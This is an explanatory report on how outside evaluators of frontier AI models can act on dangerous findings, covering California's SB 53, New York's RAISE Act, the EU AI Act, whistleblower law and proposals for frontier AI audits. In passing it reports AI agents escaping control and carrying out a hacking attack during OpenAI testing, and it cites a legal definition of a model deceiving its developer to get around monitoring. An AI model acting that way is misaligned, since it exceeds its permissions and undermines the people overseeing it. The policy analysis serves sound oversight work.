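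The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework or for making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The law does not let anyone block a release. But the Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also has other powers. He served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September 2026 and sued the company under older laws in November, as the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced.

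The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows much the same pattern, with higher fines. A large developer must file a disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but the statement covers matters such as who owns the company, so the requirement is not close to a safety licence. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, notes that a new state office can also make rules requiring more reporting.

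The EU AI Office has by far the strongest powers on paper. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, it can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. The act allowed enforcement to begin on August 2, 2026. A developer could avoid some of these powers by launching elsewhere first, but Europeans would still be at risk if someone used the model to make a pathogen that spread.

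A developer's response depends heavily on the size of the possible fine. Suppose the invented developer from earlier, for which withdrawing a model would cost $50 million, has annual revenue of $20 billion. A European fine could reach $600 million, so withdrawal makes sense if the developer puts the chance of the maximum fine above about 8%. A single $1 million fine in California wouldn't justify withdrawal even if it were certain, but it might justify a $500,000 filter if the developer thought a fine more likely than not.

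Neither of the two testing institutes can threaten developers with fines. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, Britain's AI Security Institute said the science was too immature for it to certify that a model is safe. It described its role as informing governments and acting as a "constructive partner" to developers. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, also depends on developers' cooperation. In September 2026, according to the California Attorney General, a coalition of 25 attorneys general asked Congress for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing, which suggests that CAISI could not already impose it.

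A report to either institute could still have some effect, because developers want to stay on good terms with national governments and the institutes can pass a warning to officials who have more power. But the developer would be responding to its guess about what those officials might do.

### A capability is not an incident

California and New York both invite the public to report critical safety incidents, which seems like the obvious channel for an evaluator. The *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page from California's emergency services office, Cal OES, links to a portal where anyone can file a report confidentially.

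A result showing that a model could help a novice make a pathogen doesn't meet the definition of an incident, because nobody has made the pathogen. Most of the incidents the California Legislature listed involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York uses the same list.

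Yet both laws cover this kind of danger, since they define catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with biological weapons, if the model could foreseeably contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The laws exclude risks from material that people can find in a similar form without an AI model, so a developer might reply that the same information is available elsewhere. The evaluator would need evidence that the model added something, for example from a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues.

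An evaluator in this position would probably do better to write to the Attorney General and argue that the developer is breaking its framework. How easy that is depends on what the framework promises. xAI's framework of June 2026 has no numerical limit for biological risk, so it would be hard to show that a high score broke it.

In February 2026 a watchdog group publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

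### What a confidentiality agreement permits

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published make an exception for disclosures "required by law or court order". Anyone making such a disclosure must try to limit it, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. So OpenAI would learn of the disclosure and could argue for keeping the material secret.

The exception covers only disclosures that are "required". SB 53 and the RAISE Act let members of the public report incidents, but they don't oblige an outside evaluator to report anything. The exception therefore covers an evaluator that answers a subpoena but not one that volunteers a finding. The published excerpts about suppliers contain no such exception, although a valid court order would normally override a private contract.

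This creates a timing problem, because officials are unlikely to send a subpoena about a finding they've never heard of. They could work out whom to ask, since developers often name their evaluators publicly. Under SB 53, a large developer must also say how far third-party evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it can wait until the day of release.

The excerpts still let an evaluator share what it knew before it worked with OpenAI and what is already public. It can also describe the industry in general terms. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported that METR and similar groups had testified to Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or restrain them with prompts. Testimony like that can help lawmakers write rules, but it doesn't identify which specific model may soon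 be dangerous.

### Whom whistleblower laws protect

SB 53 overrides confidentiality agreements for some employees. A developer can't use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and it can't punish the employee for doing so. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, or that the developer has broken the law.

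The California Legislature defined a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The definition doesn't specify the employer, so a lawyer could argue that the law also protects employees of METR or SecureBio who assess such risks. Relying on that argument would be risky. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes the protections as covering employees of developers, and other parts of the law, such as a duty to put up notices in the developer's workplace, fit that reading much better. An independent contractor, who isn't an employee at all, has an even weaker claim.

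The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. US federal trade secret law offers broader protection, covering any individual who gives a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But releasing a dangerous model isn't itself illegal in the United States, so the evaluator would have to suspect an actual violation. The protection applies to claims under trade secret law, but a developer might still sue for breach of contract.

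EU law gives broader protection. The Whistleblower Directive covers employees, self-employed people and the staff of contractors and suppliers, and the AI Act extends it to people who report violations of that act. They aren't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believe the report is necessary to reveal a violation. An American evaluator with a contract under American law couldn't be sure of the same protection in the United States.

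### A finding three weeks before release

Suppose an evaluator has signed a contract like OpenAI's. Three weeks before launch, it finds that the model gives novices serious help with a pathogen. The developer thinks its filters are good enough and plans to launch on schedule. The evaluator has several options.

1. Send the finding to the developer in writing. The contract clearly allows this. The developer might delay the launch or improve its filters. If it later told the public that the risk was low, it would also find it harder to use SB 53's defence for statements made reasonably and in good faith.
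2. Ask for permission to brief the UK institute and CAISI. OpenAI already works with both, and a developer that is confident in its filters may have little reason to refuse. Officials could then see the full evidence before the launch and raise their concerns with the company.
3. Offer a government institute the test without the result. If the evaluator wrote the test before it began the work, the contract probably leaves it free to share. An institute with its own access to the model could run the test and reach its own conclusion.
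4. Make sure the developer's own risk staff see the evidence. Those people are covered employees under SB 53, so they can take it to the Attorney General even though the evaluator may not be able to. The evaluator can't make them do it, and they may agree with their employer about the filters.
5. Answer a subpoena if one comes. The evaluator could then give officials everything, including the dangerous answers, while the developer argued over how to protect them.
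6. Test the released model and compare the results with what the developer published. If the developer's account of the risk is misleading, the evaluator can tell the Attorney General, who can seek a fine. By then the public has the model, and filters may hide the ability that caused the concern.

Reporting the finding to a government without the developer's permission is a separate choice, and only a lawyer who has read the whole contract could say whether it is lawful. It is easiest to defend if the evaluator has good reason to think the developer is breaking the law and reports to a body that enforces that law. Some courts might also refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause against someone who warned officials of a grave danger, but an evaluator couldn't count on this. Even if the evaluator decided that the danger justified the legal risk, it would still have to consider q × V, the expected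 loss of future access, because the developer might well find out.

Three weeks is very little time for officials to act. The AI Security Institute estimated that light automated testing takes one to two weeks, including the report, and that its most thorough tests, which can include trials with novices, take several weeks. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also points out that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without saying what that means.

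California took about four months to get from the attack on Hugging Face to a lawsuit, which is quick by legal standards, so a state would struggle to stop the launch in this example. The written warning to the developer seems to me the most useful step before release, because the developer can act on it at once and it may also help later.

### Warnings as evidence

Officials can use old warnings, as California did in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses and poor oversight.

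To support this, the complaint's introduction cites OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. Bonta's office argues that the warnings show OpenAI understood the danger, and that the assurances were misleading. The complaint also quotes current and former employees who saw "a meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term.

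These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The warnings in the introduction also come from OpenAI and its staff, so they don't show how much weight a court would give to an outside evaluator. But an evaluator's warning could plausibly serve the same purpose, and might do so better if it named the specific weakness that later caused harm. In a June 2026 suit against OpenAI, Florida's Attorney General alleged that the company had disregarded repeated warnings from outside experts as well as its own, although that case concerns harm to ChatGPT's users.

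A private warning can also have this effect. In a lawsuit, the state can demand the developer's internal documents, and a confidentiality agreement with an evaluator generally wouldn't keep the evaluator's report out of court. A public warning has the advantage that officials already know it exists.

Ignoring a warning could cost the developer money later. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to a disaster for which a court could award $10 billion. If ignoring the warning raises the chance of the developer having to pay that award from 20% to 60%, it adds $4 million to the expected cost of releasing the model unchanged. That would justify spending $2 million on a filter that removed most of the danger, but not withdrawing the model at a cost of $50 million.

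Developers may respond by asking for fewer warnings. A company that sees its frank statements quoted in a complaint may write more cautiously, or decide not to invite an evaluator who might put something damaging in writing. SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments. The summaries must say how far outside evaluators took part, but a developer could comply by truthfully reporting that none did.

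### Reports that officials ignore, hide or exploit

Officials may do nothing with a report. In both California and New York, the state must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. New York's new office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state has since added staff, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported a dedicated enforcement unit in November. Even so, a small office would find it hard to judge a disputed virology result without help from a body like CAISI.

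Officials can also get much less information than they want, even when they make a legal demand. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The subpoenas were still useful, because OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas METR and Redwood Research had examined only a single attack at OpenAI's invitation.

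Secrecy is harder to fix because it also makes reports safe to send. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public records laws. They will publish anonymised, combined summaries each year, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, but an outsider couldn't tell from these whether officials had acted on a particular warning.

An evaluator that reports a dangerous capability to a government is in a position close to CERT's before it adopted its 45-day deadline. If the finding concerns a pathogen, the evaluator can't set a similar deadline for publishing the details, and even announcing the finding without details could break its contract if the model hasn't been released. The evaluator therefore has little leverage if officials do nothing.

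Sharing reports more widely among officials would help a little. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. If one state ignored a warning, another might act on it, though each additional reader would make a leak more likely.

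Governments also have aims of their own. If an evaluator finds that a model is exceptionally good at hacking, an intelligence agency could be as interested as a safety regulator, and might prefer that the developer keep the ability and share it. This worry is weaker for biology, because governments have less reason to want novices to be able to make pathogens. Politics could still distort the response. Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI, and people in that dispute could use an evaluator's report to argue their case, whatever the evaluator intended.

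An evaluator can reduce these risks by choosing who receives the report. It might report a finding about hacking to a consumer protection office rather than to a body close to the security services. For a finding about a pathogen, it may need the security services' expertise, and the AI Security Institute cites access to such expertise as a main reason for governments to run tests themselves. So the bodies best able to understand the most dangerous findings often have no power to fine the developer.

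## Refusing approval: the proposal to audit AI companies

A financial auditor reads a company's contracts, bank records and internal messages but rarely publishes any of them. Its influence comes from deciding whether to approve the company's accounts. If they are wrong and the company won't correct them, the auditor can refuse, and lenders and investors react. An AI evaluator with a similar power could put pressure on a developer without revealing details to attackers.

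### How a qualified opinion works

A company writes its own accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether they are fair in all important respects. A clean opinion means they are. In a qualified opinion, the auditor approves the accounts except for a named problem, such as an overvalued factory or a warehouse it wasn't allowed to inspect. An adverse opinion means the accounts as a whole are misleading. An auditor that couldn't get enough evidence can decline to give any opinion.

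Anything short of a clean opinion can be expensive for a company. Many loan agreements require a clean opinion, so a qualified one may let the bank raise the interest rate or demand repayment. The US securities regulator generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts with a qualified opinion. Investors who can't tell how serious the problem is may sell their shares.

Auditors seldom have to issue a qualified opinion, because a company that expects one will often correct its accounts first. Outsiders then see only a clean opinion, much as they see only a patch released promptly when a disclosure deadline works.

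### The proposal of January 2026

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a similar system for the companies that develop the most capable AI models. In an audit, as they define it, outsiders get deep but secure access to non-public information. They use it to check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and to judge its systems and practices against relevant standards.

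The audit should consider the company as a whole. An auditor that looked only at the main product could approve it while the company used a riskier model internally with fewer safeguards.

Some of the authors work for the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Brundage's institute, AVERI, helped found a forum for evaluators with METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Other authors come from UL Solutions, which tests consumer products, and the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard for AI. Several of these organisations could gain business if developers had to buy audits. They also know from experience what developers refuse to show outsiders. According to the paper, its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

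The proposal has four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor could detect | Estimated cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with several versions of one system and some internal information | Obvious failures, but not concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
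| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's workings | Careless practice and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and relevant decisions | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
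| 4, very high | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Their dates for the top two levels depend on heavy investment beginning soon.

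Auditors could ask for models without safeguards, records of computing power, incident reports and meeting notes. They might have to visit the company's premises to read the most sensitive material. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst, as financial auditors may.

The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions. The company could write a summary itself, with a statement from the auditor that it was fair. It could also correct factual errors in the draft, but the auditor would record its objections, and disputes over redactions would go to arbitration. This would leave a developer with much less control than OpenAI has under its contracts with evaluators.

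To keep auditors independent, the proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before working on an audit. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and avoid selling consulting to the companies they audit. Their payment couldn't depend on the result, and at level 3 it would have to come from someone other than the developer.

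### How a refusal meets the four conditions

A developer can use a contract to stop an evaluator from publishing, but can't easily use one to make the evaluator sign a statement it believes is false. The evaluator still needs the right to tell others that it refused, because otherwise a refusal has little more effect than a private complaint.

Credibility improves the most. A statement such as "We could not confirm that the filters work" may show an attacker which product to try, but it contains no prompts or answers, so H, the harm from speaking, is small. The auditor's main worry is therefore q × V, the expected loss of future work with the developer.

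This makes a large difference to the developer's calculation. In the earlier example where withdrawing a model would cost $50 million, the threat to publish worked only if publication would cost the developer more than $5 billion. Suppose instead that the chance of an auditor refusing approval is 0.9 if the model stays on sale and 0.1 if the developer withdraws it. The developer should withdraw the model when

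(0.9 − 0.1) × L > $50 million

so L has to be above $62.5 million. A few large contracts that depended on the approval could be worth that much. If no contract, law or insurance policy depends on it, L is close to zero and the developer can ignore even a certain refusal.

The third condition, an available fix, is easier to meet when an auditor refuses approval than when an evaluator publishes a capability finding, because the developer can earn approval by strengthening its filters. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to be able to fix problems before the results come out.

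A company can also get approval more easily by promising less. Auditors judge a company partly against its own claims, and xAI has already removed its numerical limit for the virology test. An auditor could object to the missing limit only if some outside standard required one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing regulations contain few such standards and mostly require companies to have a safety policy of some kind.

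### Who demanded an audit by late 2026

In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) points out that audits only produce information, which others must act on. *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports a similar warning from a former head of responsible AI work at Meta, who said outside testing alone wouldn't make frontier models safe.

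Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's new law as the first in the United States to require outside audits of large AI developers. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

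This gives an unfavourable report some force, because the state's Attorney General could use it to seek a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. But the audit tests compliance with the law, which largely means publishing a safety framework and following it. A developer with a vague framework could pass while selling a dangerous model, and a developer that failed wouldn't automatically have to withdraw anything.

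Other governments had asked for less. The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to get independent evaluations, at least where they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026. Requiring an evaluation is also less demanding than requiring approval of the whole company. California passed two laws in 2026 setting up standards and a registry for AI auditors, and Virginia ordered a study of licensing them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

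More requirements may follow. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In September it supported another proposal for mandatory outside audits, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A large developer may accept audits more readily if its rivals have to pay for them too.

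Insurers were mostly not yet demanding audits. When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January, some insurers were starting to exclude harm caused by AI, while others were offering special policies. The AI Underwriting Company's proposed standard would let insurers offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. None of this shows that an insurer had refused to cover a frontier developer because it lacked an audit.

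Customers already have this kind of influence over ordinary computer security. Businesses commonly ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor gives an opinion on security controls, and some leading AI developers get one. The report doesn't cover whether a model helps people make pathogens. Governments are large customers too, but in January Brundage and colleagues were still urging them to make frontier audits a condition of buying AI.

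They also suggested that a developer or its customers could use an audit in court as evidence of reasonable care. That would give companies a reason to want approval, though a weaker one than a court order. California has asked for an injunction in its suit against OpenAI, so a court might eventually order outside checks.

The strongest demand for audits in the United States therefore came from a state law that would not require them for more than a year. Until then, most of an auditor's leverage depended on developers expecting that someone would later care about its opinion.

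### Auditors that developers choose and pay

Financial auditing shows how this can go wrong. Arthur Andersen earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed.

The Illinois law bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues recognise that an auditor under such rules might still soften its findings to keep a client.

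Brundage and colleagues would also like auditors to avoid depending heavily on any one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from one client. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need ten clients of equal size to stay at 10%, and there may not be ten who want a full audit. They suggest that the limit could be higher or that auditors could also work outside frontier AI. They also call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, but don't recommend a particular one.

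Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, had already proposed a pooled fund. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, even $10 million could pay for up to ten level 2 audits.

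The fund would reduce q × V, because a developer couldn't punish an assessor by giving the next contract to someone else. The developer could still stop contributing, unless a law made the payments compulsory. The fund wouldn't solve the access problem either, since METR already refuses payment and still depends on developers' goodwill. Koivula and Tlaie would also penalize companies that retaliate, which could help if someone had the power to enforce the penalties.

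### Switching to a lenient auditor

A developer that expects a bad report may hire a different auditor. In the short term it will have few to choose from, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on dedicated safety evaluations of frontier AI. Compulsory audits will attract new firms, and some may compete for clients by auditing less thoroughly.

Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts and an oversight body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation. The body would be modeled on the board Congress created after Enron to oversee US financial auditors. California's registry is a small step in this direction, because only registered auditors will be able to offer AI audits there.

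Reputation also restrains auditors to some extent. Arthur Andersen collapsed after Enron did, so other firms know that a false approval can destroy them. But that punishment came after investors had lost their money, and it would be even less use after an attack with a pathogen.

A listed company in the United States must announce when it changes auditors, and the departing auditor must state whether it agrees with the company's explanation for the change. A similar rule for AI would let an evaluator leave and warn outsiders about a serious disagreement, without revealing anything about the model that would help an attacker.

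### When outsiders can't read the silence

If a developer publishes no audit, outsiders can't tell whether the auditor refused approval, the audit is late, or the developer never hired an auditor. METR's pilot had this problem, because companies could leave silently.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes an approach in which the developer decides when to involve outside assessors and how deeply, which makes such silence even harder to interpret. The Forum, whose members are AI developers, says outside assessments should be used "where appropriate" and can complement a developer's internal process but not replace it. Assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, try different methods or supply missing expertise.

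All three kinds of help could improve a developer's decisions, and the Forum says its report doesn't cover auditing more broadly. But where outside assessment is optional, customers and officials can't conclude from its absence that anything is wrong, and the developer has no approval to lose.

If audits followed a fixed schedule, people could infer much more from silence. Once the Illinois audits begin, a large developer that gets no audit will be breaking the law. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker listing each company's auditor and latest audit conclusions, so that anyone could see when an audit was overdue.

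Outsiders could still read too much into a published approval. A level 1 auditor trusts most of what the company tells it, but customers may see only that the company passed. Brundage and colleagues would have each approval state its assurance level and lapse when the system changes significantly, which would help with outdated approvals. But the tests themselves may also be poor, and an auditor using a bad test could approve a dangerous model in good faith. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want.
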